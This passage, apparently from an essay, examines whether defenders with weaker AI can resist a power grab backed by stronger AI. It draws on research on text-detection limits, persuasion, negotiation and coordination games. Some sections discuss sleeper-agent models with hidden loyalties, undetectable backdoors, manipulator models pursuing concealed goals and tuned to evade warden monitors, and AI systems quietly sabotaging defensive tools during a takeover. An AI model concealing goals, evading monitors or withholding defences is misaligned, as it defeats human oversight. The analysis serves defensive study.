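An attacker who fabricates evidence can choose how hard the fabrication is to recognise. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023) proves a limit on how well any detector, however capable, can tell machine-made text from human text.

The limit depends on the total variation (TV) between machine and human text. A detector's hit rate is the share of machine texts it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of human texts it flags. TV is the largest gap between these rates that any detector could achieve. It is 0 if the machine writes exactly as people do and 1 if the two never produce the same text. With a TV of 0.1, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 11% of machine texts.

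Researchers usually summarise a detector's quality with a number called AUROC. This is the probability that the detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The hit rate can never be higher than the false-alarm rate plus TV, and it can never be higher than 1. Averaging that ceiling over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 1 gives the bound:

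AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.5, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. If TV is 0.1, the best possible AUROC is 0.595, which is not much better than chance.

When an attacker uses a model that imitates people more closely, the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine output shrinks, which lowers the limit on how well any detector can perform. The defender can't raise that limit by building a better detector, so even a model as strong as the attacker's wouldn't help. Detectors may have improved since 2023, but the limit still applies to them. The same mathematics applies to images and recordings.

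Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that defenders often have more than one text to examine. If independent texts come from the same source, small differences add up, and the combined TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of texts grows. By a standard inequality, n texts have a combined TV of at least 1 − (1 − TV²)^(n/2), where TV is the value for a single text. If that value is 0.1, 100 texts have a combined TV of at least 0.39, and 500 have at least 0.91.

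According to the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), defenders can collect that many texts from a chatbot or an automated social media account, but not from a single essay. They therefore have a good chance of exposing a network of fake accounts that posts all day. A forged order sent to a barracks on the night of a coup is more like the single essay. The calculation also applies to the best possible detector. To build anything close to it, defenders would need examples of the attacker's model's output, and they may have none if the attacker has never released the model.

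Sadasivan and colleagues note that developers can avoid the limit by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that makes a model's output differ more from human text. But a dominant actor has no reason to watermark its own forgeries.

Defenders can avoid much of the problem by signing genuine documents and having soldiers ignore any order without a valid signature. Checking a signature doesn't get harder as the attacker's forgeries improve. Signing works well for official orders but badly for leaks, because a soldier who secretly records the plotters can't get them to sign the recording, and they can dismiss it as a fake.

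### Recognising a flaw and finding one

Software flaws provide some of the best evidence on what weaker models can notice. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown flaws. Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE tested whether cheaper models could recognise the flaws that Anthropic had used as examples.

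One was a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that lets an attacker take complete control of some machines over a network. Fort showed eight small or cheap models, most of them open, the function that contained the flaw and some facts about how the system uses that function. All eight recognised the flaw. The smallest model uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process).

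The models' results differed much more on a subtler flaw that had been in the related system OpenBSD for 27 years. One open model identified the whole chain of errors and proposed essentially the right fix. Another, which had done well on the FreeBSD flaw, classified the code as robust.

After a reader's challenge, Fort also gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD function. With three runs per model on each version, they had flagged the flawed function in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the repaired one in 12 of 18. Only one model was right every time. A program that flagged everything would also have scored perfectly on the flawed version, so that score alone is weak evidence that a model can tell good code from bad.

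False alarms matter even more when nobody knows where to look. If one function in a system of 100,000 is flawed, a model that flags two-thirds of the sound functions would produce about 67,000 false alarms, and even a rate of 1% would produce 1,000. Monitoring a ministry's orders or a data centre's jobs presents the same difficulty, since nearly all of them are innocent. Anthropic's system could check suspected software flaws by trying to make the program crash, but there is no equivalent test for a suspicious appointment.

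*Needles and haystacks*, by Semgrep, another security company, made the search somewhat more realistic by giving models the whole file that contained the FreeBSD flaw. The best open model, Qwen 3.6-plus, identified the right function in only one of eight attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 identified it in two and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in seven, though Opus 4.6 named something else first each time. When Semgrep showed the models only the relevant function, all three frontier models it tested recognised the flaw.

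Even this was easier than an unaided search, because Semgrep had already chosen the file. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated? Yes and no*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises people who cited Fort's tests as proof that a cheap model could find the same flaws when pointed at a large body of code. Fort had not claimed this, and wrote that the tests did not show open models discovering and exploiting the flaw on their own.

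He argues that the system around the model matters more than the model. A good system narrows the search, runs cheap models over everything and filters out false alarms. In a reply on the forum LessWrong, he said that critics were confusing his small tests with AISLE's working system, which he considers a match for Mythos at finding unknown flaws. AISLE reports more than 180 externally confirmed flaws in over 30 projects, including all 12 that the encryption library OpenSSL fixed in one security release. But AISLE sells this system and has used a range of models in it, including Anthropic's. Its record is good evidence for expert search, but weaker evidence that small open models are enough.

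These tests are also from the first half of 2026. By October, the best open model had overtaken GPT-5.4 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. Old, accidental flaws don't become harder to find as attackers improve, so open models will probably become good enough to find many of them. Anthropic expects language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because defenders can fix software before releasing it, although attackers may have the advantage at first.

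A dominant actor that plants a flaw on purpose could test it against every open model and keep rewriting the code until none of them detected it. The defenders' models would then do worse on this flaw than on accidental ones of similar complexity, and no test based on the Mythos flaws would reveal the difference.

### Hidden loyalties

An AI model with a hidden loyalty is like software with a planted flaw, except that auditors can't read its weights as they would read code. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", experimental models that conceal their real goals until they can act on them.

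AI as strong as the developer's would help auditors detect a hidden loyalty, but it might not be enough. Cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, whoever trains a model can hide behaviour in it that no feasible amount of questioning will reveal. When behaviour is hidden this way, an auditor who questions the model does no better with AI as strong as the developer's than with much weaker AI.

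Auditors therefore need to see how the developer made the model. Forethought recommends that they examine the training data and code as well as the finished system, and that developers tell outsiders how they use their computing power. An auditor with the training data can look for examples that teach loyalty to one person. A fingerprint of the weights can then confirm that the army installs the same model the auditor checked. Capable AI would search the data faster, but it can't search data that the developer hasn't handed over.

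### Access to information

On 15 July 2026, Anthropic was using its most capable model only internally. Outsiders without special access couldn't have tested it, however good their own AI was.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) explained why the company thought the danger from its models was low. It claimed, among other things, that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that there was little risk that someone had deliberately trained a model to pursue the wrong goals. A hidden loyalty would be an example of this deliberately engineered misalignment.

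*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader with much better AI but only the public version would not have seen those examples.

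Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff much the same access as its own employees, though the reviewers had worked without it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. According to Dmytro Sizov (2026) of the Ukrainian site InternetUA, the six have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't block their reports, but it can require them to remove narrow categories of information agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models work. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

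The first results from this closer access, published on 5 November, concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on the private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

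The public can't check most of the reasoning behind this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster. Secrecy that protects a company's lead therefore also limits what other defenders can verify.

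Even with access, METR's staff could not settle every question. Much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about how to combine it. Better AI might help people make that kind of judgement, but only if they have the evidence.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. But bank examiners have legal powers, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it. A company planning a power grab could refuse such an arrangement or end it before the power grab began, though people could notice the evaluators' sudden removal without AI.

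## Independent advice: persuasion, bargaining and strategy

Once defenders suspect a power grab, they have to decide how to respond. A legislator may have to judge whether a president's request for emergency powers is genuine. An army chief may be receiving skilful arguments for keeping troops in their barracks, and a regional government may be bargaining over the terms of its cooperation. All of them could consult an AI adviser, but the dominant actor would have a better one.

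### Whether strategy has a ceiling

The general argument that a weaker adviser would be good enough comes from *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, a 2022 essay by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman. They were responding to the fear that an AI with its own long-term goals would outwit humanity. Such an AI would face people who also had AI tools, so Barak and Edelman compared a firm run entirely by AI with one whose human chief executive had AI engineers and advisers. They expected the all-AI firm to have little advantage.

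Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people by a wide margin at engineering but not at leadership. They reason that others can judge an engineer's product, such as a bridge design or a piece of software, on its merits, but nobody can assess a leader's strategy with confidence until it has played out.

One reason is that extra intelligence adds little to long-range planning. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a rule of thumb for the next few days, but neither does much better than the seasonal average for a date several months away. Politics involves many people who are hard to predict, so a brilliant planner should lose most of its advantage over a competent one as they plan further ahead.

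Barak and Edelman also argue that checking a plan is easier than finding it. An AI adviser can explain that selling a product at a loss will win market share, and its client can judge the explanation. Some plans have no short explanation, like a chess sacrifice that works only because there is a good answer to every possible reply. They doubt that such plans are much use in a world full of accidents.

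Finally, they thought long-term strategists would be hard to train. If each step of a plan has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, about 37% of attempts get through 100 steps, but only about 0.004% get through 1,000. A system that learns only from the final result would almost never see a success. Developers have since relied heavily on this kind of learning, known as reinforcement learning, to train language models such as DeepSeek-R1. It works best where a computer can check the answer and the model can try again, but a model can't retry a real constitutional crisis.

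The evidence that greater intelligence stops improving strategy beyond some point is weak. Barak and Edelman cite scores from Swedish army entrance tests, in which the heads of the largest companies averaged 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, mayors 0.6 and doctors 1.2. They argue that if strategy rewarded raw information processing, leaders would come from the top 0.1%. But voters and company boards choose leaders for many other reasons, and a comparison among people can't show how much an adviser far more intelligent than any human would add.

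Chess is evidence against this view. In the 1990s and 2000s, people working with chess programs consistently beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman note that no major tournament of this kind seems to have taken place since DeepMind's AlphaZero, presumably because the human partner no longer adds anything. Chess has no accidents or hidden information, so this doesn't refute them, but it does mean that the ceiling depends on how unpredictable the situation is. A ten-year campaign to weaken the courts is very unpredictable. Seizing a capital overnight is much more like chess, because it involves a few buildings, a few military units and a known chain of command.

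Their argument also helps defenders less than it first appears to. It assumes that people have powerful AI for short-term work, where Barak and Edelman expect AI's advantages to be greatest. In a power grab, the dominant actor would have better AI for that work than the defenders. Even if it couldn't out-plan them over ten years, it might write better software, find more security flaws and draft better legal arguments over ten days.

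### Forecasting and irreducible error

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They argued that chance makes a large amount of error unavoidable in both tasks, and that people already perform close to that limit.

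A standard measure of forecasting shows what this means. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event's true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is the irreducible error. For an event with a true probability of 30%, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21. A forecaster who says 40% expects 0.22, and one who says 50% expects 0.25. Perfect judgement therefore improves on the 40% guess by only 0.01. If political forecasting works like this, an adviser six months behind the frontier will make only slightly worse forecasts.

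However, the true probability in this formula depends on what the forecaster knows. A journalist might give a coup a 30% chance when the general who has set the date is almost certain it will happen. The dominant actor knows its own plans and can change them after learning what the defenders expect, so the defenders would find a power grab harder to forecast than an election. Better reasoning would only partly make up for this disadvantage, because much of it comes from the defenders' lack of information.

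Critics reject the prediction itself. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says that events have already disproved the claims about forecasting and persuasion, or soon will. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* goes further, predicting that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself in a loop, and that this will produce models so capable that today's estimates of AI's limits will be irrelevant.

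Even if AI forecasts better than people, how strong an AI defenders need depends on how much better the best AI is. If chance limits the best AI to forecasting only slightly better than a good human team, a weaker model could come close to matching it. The gap between the dominant actor's forecasts and the defenders' could be larger if the best AI is far better than people.

### What makes AI persuasive

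Researchers have measured persuasion in much more detail. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation, and varied the models and their instructions to find out what affected persuasiveness.

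| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.50 |
| Picking the most promising of several replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Information about the person | 0.43 |

The researchers estimated that a hundredfold increase in computing power would make a model 3.19 points more persuasive. OpenAI's change to GPT-4o's post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text, added more than that. Persuasion rises with the logarithm of computing power, so a dominant actor would need another hundredfold increase for each further gain of about three points.

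That favours the sufficiency view, but not decisively, because one post-training method had a larger effect than a hundredfold increase in scale, and a company could keep such a method secret.

A small model can also match a large one at persuasion if a second model chooses its replies. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind, then used it to choose among at least 12 replies at every turn. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1-8B, an open model small enough for a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. But the model that chose the replies was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had adapted through OpenAI's service, so the experiment doesn't show that defenders could have built this system without a leading company's help.

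Persuasiveness seems to depend mainly on the quantity of information. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The claims didn't have to be true. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to argue with facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

### AI against expert persuaders

A follow-up paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with the best human persuaders the researchers could recruit. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still shifted people's views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points, and none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies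 had a higher estimated effect than AI's average.

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The gap was still 4.1 points. It disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half.

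This finding suggests that much of AI's advantage over people comes from writing quickly and fluently and drawing on many facts. Open models are also fast and fluent, so defenders who use one should get much of the same advantage over an unaided person. But the experiment didn't compare strong and weak AI persuaders under these conditions, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage an older model would keep.

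The results count against the idea that trained people are already near the limit of persuasion, at least in writing. They don't settle Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction about people acting against their own interests. In the study's test of behaviour, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and AI raised donations by 14.7 pence more than professional canvassers did. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test with a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity willingly, so such a test reveals little about persuading them to do something dangerous.

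AI's effect on political attitudes also mostly wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. That should be reassuring about slow propaganda, since an attacker would have to keep returning to the same audience. It is less reassuring about a coup, in which a colonel might have to believe a false story for only one night.

### Undoing persuasion

A ceiling on persuasion would limit both the attacker and an adviser who tries to change the person's mind back. Suppose the attacker's AI moves somebody by 12 points, and the defenders' AI was trained with a hundredth as much computing power. On the 2025 estimate, the defenders' AI would be about 3 points less persuasive, so it could move the person back by about 9, leaving the attacker a gain of about 3. This assumes that the second effect simply subtracts from the first, which may be wrong, and that the person is willing to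 have a second long conversation.

The defender's task may also be harder than the attacker's, because checking a false claim usually takes longer than making one. In a 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI persuader made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. People's sense that it had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

However, an adviser may only need to warn the person that somebody is trying to manipulate them, rather than win the argument. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain et al., 2026) tested this with 120 people who made decisions with help from an AI. In one task they chose between two job candidates, and in another they decided how much access to their files to give a coding assistant. Sometimes the AI helping them had a hidden goal, such as getting them to hire the weaker candidate. A second AI, the warden,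 read the conversation and could send the person private warnings, but it couldn't block anything.

Adding a warden reduced the hidden goal's success rate from 65.4% to 30.4%, even though the warden was an older and weaker model than the manipulator. The benefit was smallest in the hiring task, where it could have been due to chance.

The researchers then ran thousands of simulated conversations, with AI models also playing the people, to see how much the warden's capability mattered.

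| Warden | Manipulator's success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Weak | 13.5% |
| Medium | 12.8% |
| As strong as the manipulator | 10.8% |

A weak warden achieved almost nine-tenths of the reduction that a fully matched one did. In OpenAI's family of models, the weak warden was GPT-4o mini and the manipulator was GPT-5.4, which came out about 20 months later, a gap much longer than the current lag between open and closed models. This is the best experimental evidence for the sufficiency view on any task in this area.

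An important limit of the experiment is that the manipulators were ordinary commercial models, instructed to pursue a hidden goal but not trained to get past a warden. A dominant actor could download the defenders' warden and practise against it until the warnings stopped. The experiment therefore measured how the defence performs before the attacker does anything to raise c, the rate in the moving-threshold formula at which the attacker's strength makes the task harder.

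Wardens also gave false alarms, reducing the success rate of honest assistants by 8.6 percentage points with real people and by 14.8 points in the simulations. During a crisis, officials who distrust every message could help the plotters as much as officials who are deceived.

Some protection requires no AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a persuasive chatbot. The chatbot moved people by 12.6 points when they saw no notice and by 13.1 when they saw a label identifying it as AI, which nearly everyone had realised anyway. The effect fell to 6.3 points when the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose.

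A vaguer warning may not be enough. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested a chatbot that steered shoppers towards sponsored products. When those products were labelled and shoppers were told about the promotion in advance, the share who chose one was 5.7 points lower, at 55.5%, but that difference could be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to hide its intent lowered the share to 40.7%, which suggests that persuaders lose some of their power when they work covertly.

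A dominant actor wouldn't publish its chatbot's instructions, so somebody else would have to discover and announce what the chatbot was trying to do. Leaked instructions might then protect people better than a smarter adviser could.

### Bargaining with a weaker agent

Someone trying to take power would have to strike deals with generals, party leaders, companies and foreign governments. Several experiments have tested what happens when one side's AI negotiator is stronger than the other's.

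Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace for 69 of the company's employees. AI agents interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, then haggled for them without consulting them again. Anthropic ran four versions of the market. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model, and two gave each person an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. The employees exchanged real goods on the terms reached in one of the Opus-only versions.

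On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was about a fifth of the $12 median price. In one case, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, and an Opus agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65.

The people with the weaker agent didn't notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both parties, people with Haiku rated their deals at 4.06 on average, and people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. This was a small experiment among friendly colleagues, but it shows a problem for the sufficiency view, which is that defenders can't conclude their adviser is good enough just because they are satisfied with it.

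An earlier study, *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), found that the disadvantage depends on whether the weaker agent is buying or selling. It had nine models negotiate over real products such as cars and electronics. When GPT-3.5, the weakest model, was the seller, the average discount differed by only 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyers, but when it was the buyer, the average discount differed by 14.9 points between sellers. Within one family of open models, larger models got better deals in both roles. Weak agents also made mistakes such as spending more than the buyer's budget.

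More recent evidence suggests that such mistakes largely disappear once models are capable enough, though differences in bargaining remain. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models over supply contracts, in which the buyer knew more about demand than the seller. The cheapest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, mid-range models in 0.6%, and the best models in none.

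Avoiding a disastrous deal therefore looks like a task with a fixed threshold, and Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for models below it. Getting a good share of the benefits does not seem to have such a threshold. When they replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini and kept the same seller, the buyer's share fell from 37.9% to 35.2%.

Models from different companies also had different bargaining habits, and the best of Alibaba's Qwen models was the weakest seller when it faced other companies' top models. But by far the biggest influence on who got the larger share, ahead of capability, was how patient the instructions told each agent to be. This accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment's design could explain. In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference, probably because Liang and Xu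 gave both agents an explicit cost of delay, whereas Anthropic's participants mostly asked for a tone of voice.

A defender with a weaker adviser may therefore do better than one with a stronger adviser, if the first can safely wait and the second can't. A court with secure funding and judges whom nobody can dismiss can safely wait, but a provincial governor who relies on the capital for salaries can't.

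Small losses can still add up. A legislature that gives up 5% of its remaining powers in each of 20 deals ends with about 36% of what it had, even if every deal looked fair at the time. A weak adviser might approve all 20 because none is disastrous on its own. Defenders therefore also need to set a limit in advance on the total they will give up.

### Why a weaker adviser can be worth more

All these experiments assume the adviser is on its client's side. A model that the dominant actor runs on its own computers may not be. That actor could change the model's instructions, read defenders' questions, or switch it off.

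Suppose a model on the defenders' own machines gives good advice in 70% of difficult cases and a stronger hosted model does so in 90%. If the host corrupts the advice in a fifth of the cases, the hosted model is right 72% of the time, which is still slightly better than the local model. If the host corrupts a quarter, that falls to about 68%, and the local model is better. The host would also choose which cases to corrupt, presumably the ones that matter most, so a legislator could get excellent help with the budget for years and bad advice only on the night of an emergency vote.

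Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies that build the most persuasive models could tilt political contests by choosing which positions those models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to them. A host could also corrupt a model's advice subtly, by leaving its answers accurate but making it slower to suggest resistance or more inclined to recommend waiting for a court ruling.

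People can also lose access to AI advisers when nobody is plotting a coup. A US export-control order on 12 June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for everyone, and they did not return until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The episode showed that a government can use powers it already has to remove the best available advisers from everyone at once. The models were unavailable for 19 days, much longer than the two days in which a coup can be over.

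Stanford FSI reports that the blocking of Anthropic's Fable model reinforced the focus in middle powers and emerging economies on their dependence on foreign AI. Their AI debates mostly concern assured access and foreign control, and much less large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks.

If defenders run a downloaded model on their own computers, nobody else can read their questions or switch it off. But whoever trained the model could have given it a hidden loyalty, and it still needs reliable information about what is happening. Defenders could reduce the risk of a hidden loyalty by consulting several models from developers with opposing interests. For example, an American company and a Chinese one are unlikely to want the same person to win a power struggle in a third country. Defenders could also keep using the hosted model for questions that reveal nothing sensitive, and have the local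 one check its reasoning.

### Shared blind spots and sabotaged tools

Consulting several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two models each miss 10% of the dangers in a plan. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 1% of the dangers. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, both miss 5.5%, so the second model catches less than half of the dangers the first one misses.

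Different models could easily make the same mistakes, because many developers train their models partly on the outputs of stronger ones. A model that learns from a dominant actor's answers may also copy their omissions. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, raised a version of this problem in a discussion Kokotajlo hosted about Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*. Demski argued that even hundreds of leading AI companies would all be using similar methods and data, and that there have already been cases of one company's AI behaving like another's because the other's outputs had got into its training data.

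Demski also argued that people would rely on the AI systems attempting the takeover to design defensive tools such as sensors, filters and security software, because in *AI 2027* the best AI systems are all on the same side. If one of those tools could stop the takeover, the AI systems might fail to invent it or might produce a poor version. A dominant actor with exclusive access to the best research AI could also hold back such tools by deciding which defensive projects the AI works on.

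To catch this, Tom Davidson suggested that a company ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive technologies and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts came up with an excellent idea that the AI had missed, the company would have reason to be suspicious and could train the AI not to hold back. Kokotajlo doubted that anyone would act on the result. He wrote that people outside OpenAI could already list reforms that would stop its leaders from gaining too much power, and the company's failure to adopt them has not convinced the public that it has bad intentions. In his view, there is nearly always an innocent explanation for neglecting a project. Lukas Finnveden replied that pressure from the US government and most of civil society would have a substantial effect, even if pressure from a few nonprofits would not.

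Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thought that tools from a hostile superintelligence would be unsafe even if they came with mathematical proofs, because the superintelligence would exploit errors in the proof-checking software or in people's understanding of what the proofs meant. This is a reason to prefer tools whose makers had no stake in the outcome, even if those tools are less capable.

Models and tools that defenders already have are the hardest to sabotage in this way. A dominant actor can't weaken a warden that thousands of people downloaded a year before the plot began. But it can study the warden, whose training won't cover methods of manipulation that appeared later. Somebody outside the dominant actor's control would have to keep updating it.

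## Coordinating people to refuse or resist

An officer with an excellent adviser may know that an order is illegal and still obey it, because an officer who refuses alone will probably be jailed. Refusal works when many people refuse together, so each person's expectations about what the others will do matter as much as their own view of what is right.

### Why expectations decide coups

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a data set of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. He rejects two older accounts, one that treats a coup as a small battle won by the stronger or more skilful side, and another that treats it as a violent election in which officers back the side they agree with.

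Singh describes a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. Most officers want to avoid a civil war and to be on the winning side. They join whichever side they expect to win, and by joining they make it win. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with their choice. They were thinking of their own interests and their responsibility to their soldiers. This would also explain why coups usually kill few people, as Beth Rabinowitz notes in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, since officers don't want to sacrifice their soldiers for a side that will lose.

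Coup plotters try to convince the army that they have already won. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. They seize a broadcasting station and announce that the senior commanders support them, which helps them more than explaining why their cause is just. In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, Tom Davidson describes another method from Singh's book. The plotters call the top commanders to a meeting, tell them that everyone in the room has already agreed to the coup, and wait. Some commanders may have hinted at support earlier, but nobody knows how many, so each one's silence persuades the others. Davidson argues that a tenth of an army can win this way even if most of the rest oppose it, because the opponents cannot safely find out that they are the majority.

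Defenders can use the same mechanism. In August 1991, the plotters who tried to take over the Soviet Union had far more force than their opponent, Russian president Boris Yeltsin. Yeltsin's side spread the story that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting in large numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their soldiers would obey and called off the attack on parliament at the last moment.

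It is less certain how far Singh's account generalises. His statistics show that coups led by senior officers succeed more often. He attributes this to their greater influence over what others believe, but senior officers also usually command more troops, which could explain the same result. Seven of his eight detailed cases come from Ghana. He counts a 1967 attempt there as support for his theory. The plotters did create confusion at the top of the army, but mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested them.

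Orbach adds cases in which bluffs failed because people found them implausible. In July 1944 the German officers who had tried to kill Hitler kept assuring colleagues that the whole army was with them, but their supporters began to desert once the radio announced that Hitler was alive. In Tokyo in 1936, undecided officers were starting to think the rebels would win until the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. In Turkey in 2016 the rebels captured a major television station, but President Erdoğan addressed the nation through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. In each case, one statement from someone everybody recognised had more effect than the plotters' claims about their support. Defenders may need a person the public trusts and a working way to reach people more than they need clever messages.

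### A game of refusal

Economists study this problem with a regime-change game. Applied to a power grab, the game gives the attempt a strength θ, which is the share of people who would have to refuse to cooperate for it to fail. Refusing costs a person c, and if the attempt fails, everyone who refused gains 1. A person who refuses therefore ends up with 1 − c if the attempt fails and −c if it succeeds, while a person who complies gets 0. (This c is a personal cost and has nothing to do with the c in the moving-threshold formula.)

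If everybody knew θ exactly and it lay between 0 and 1, the numbers would not determine which of two ways the game ended. Everyone might refuse because they expected everyone else to refuse, or everyone might comply because they expected everyone else to comply.

A little uncertainty removes the ambiguity. Suppose each person has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of θ and no other information about it. People refuse if their estimate is below some cut-off. Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025), in *Public Communication in Regime Change games*, set out a version of the standard solution, which has three steps:

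1. A person whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off gains nothing on average from either choice, and so must think the attempt has a probability c of failing. It fails if that person's estimate is too high by more than a certain amount.
2. If the attempt is exactly at the tipping point between failure and success, people comply only if their own estimates are too high by more than that same amount. A share c of them comply, and 1 − c refuse.
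3. At the tipping point, the share who refuse is just enough to stop the attempt, so it equals θ. The tipping point is therefore 1 − c.

Attempts weaker than 0.7 fail if c is 0.3, but only those weaker than 0.4 fail if c is 0.6. An attempt of strength 0.5 therefore fails in the first case and succeeds in the second, even though half the population could stop it in either case.

The share of people who refuse to cooperate falls sharply as an attempt's strength passes the tipping point. With c at 0.3 and estimates that are typically off by 0.1 (the standard deviation), about 94% refuse when the strength is 0.6, but only 32% refuse when it is 0.8.

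Neither side's intelligence appears in the result. As long as the plotters depend on the same people, better AI helps them only if it raises c or changes what people believe about θ. The defenders' AI has to keep c below a threshold. Against an attempt with a strength of 0.5, lowering c from 0.6 to 0.45 changes the outcome, but lowering it further to 0.1 has no additional effect. A fixed level of capability could therefore be enough for this task, if the plotters can't keep pushing c back up.

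Much of the work that lowers c is also easy. A civil servant could use a modest model to find out which law protects someone who refuses an illegal order, and a union could use one to help share out its strike fund. Some of the work needs no AI. Suppose 1,000 officers each sign a sealed promise to refuse if at least 600 others do, and a program opens the promises only when there are enough of them. The officers could then find out that they are the majority before exposing themselves. The program has to count the promises, keep them secret and check that each signature belongs to a real officer. But it can't make anyone keep a promise, and the officers would have to set it up before the crisis.

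People who will refuse whatever happens make refusal safer for everyone else. Lukyanov and Makhmudova include a share α of such committed people, and the tipping point becomes

α + (1 − α)(1 − c)

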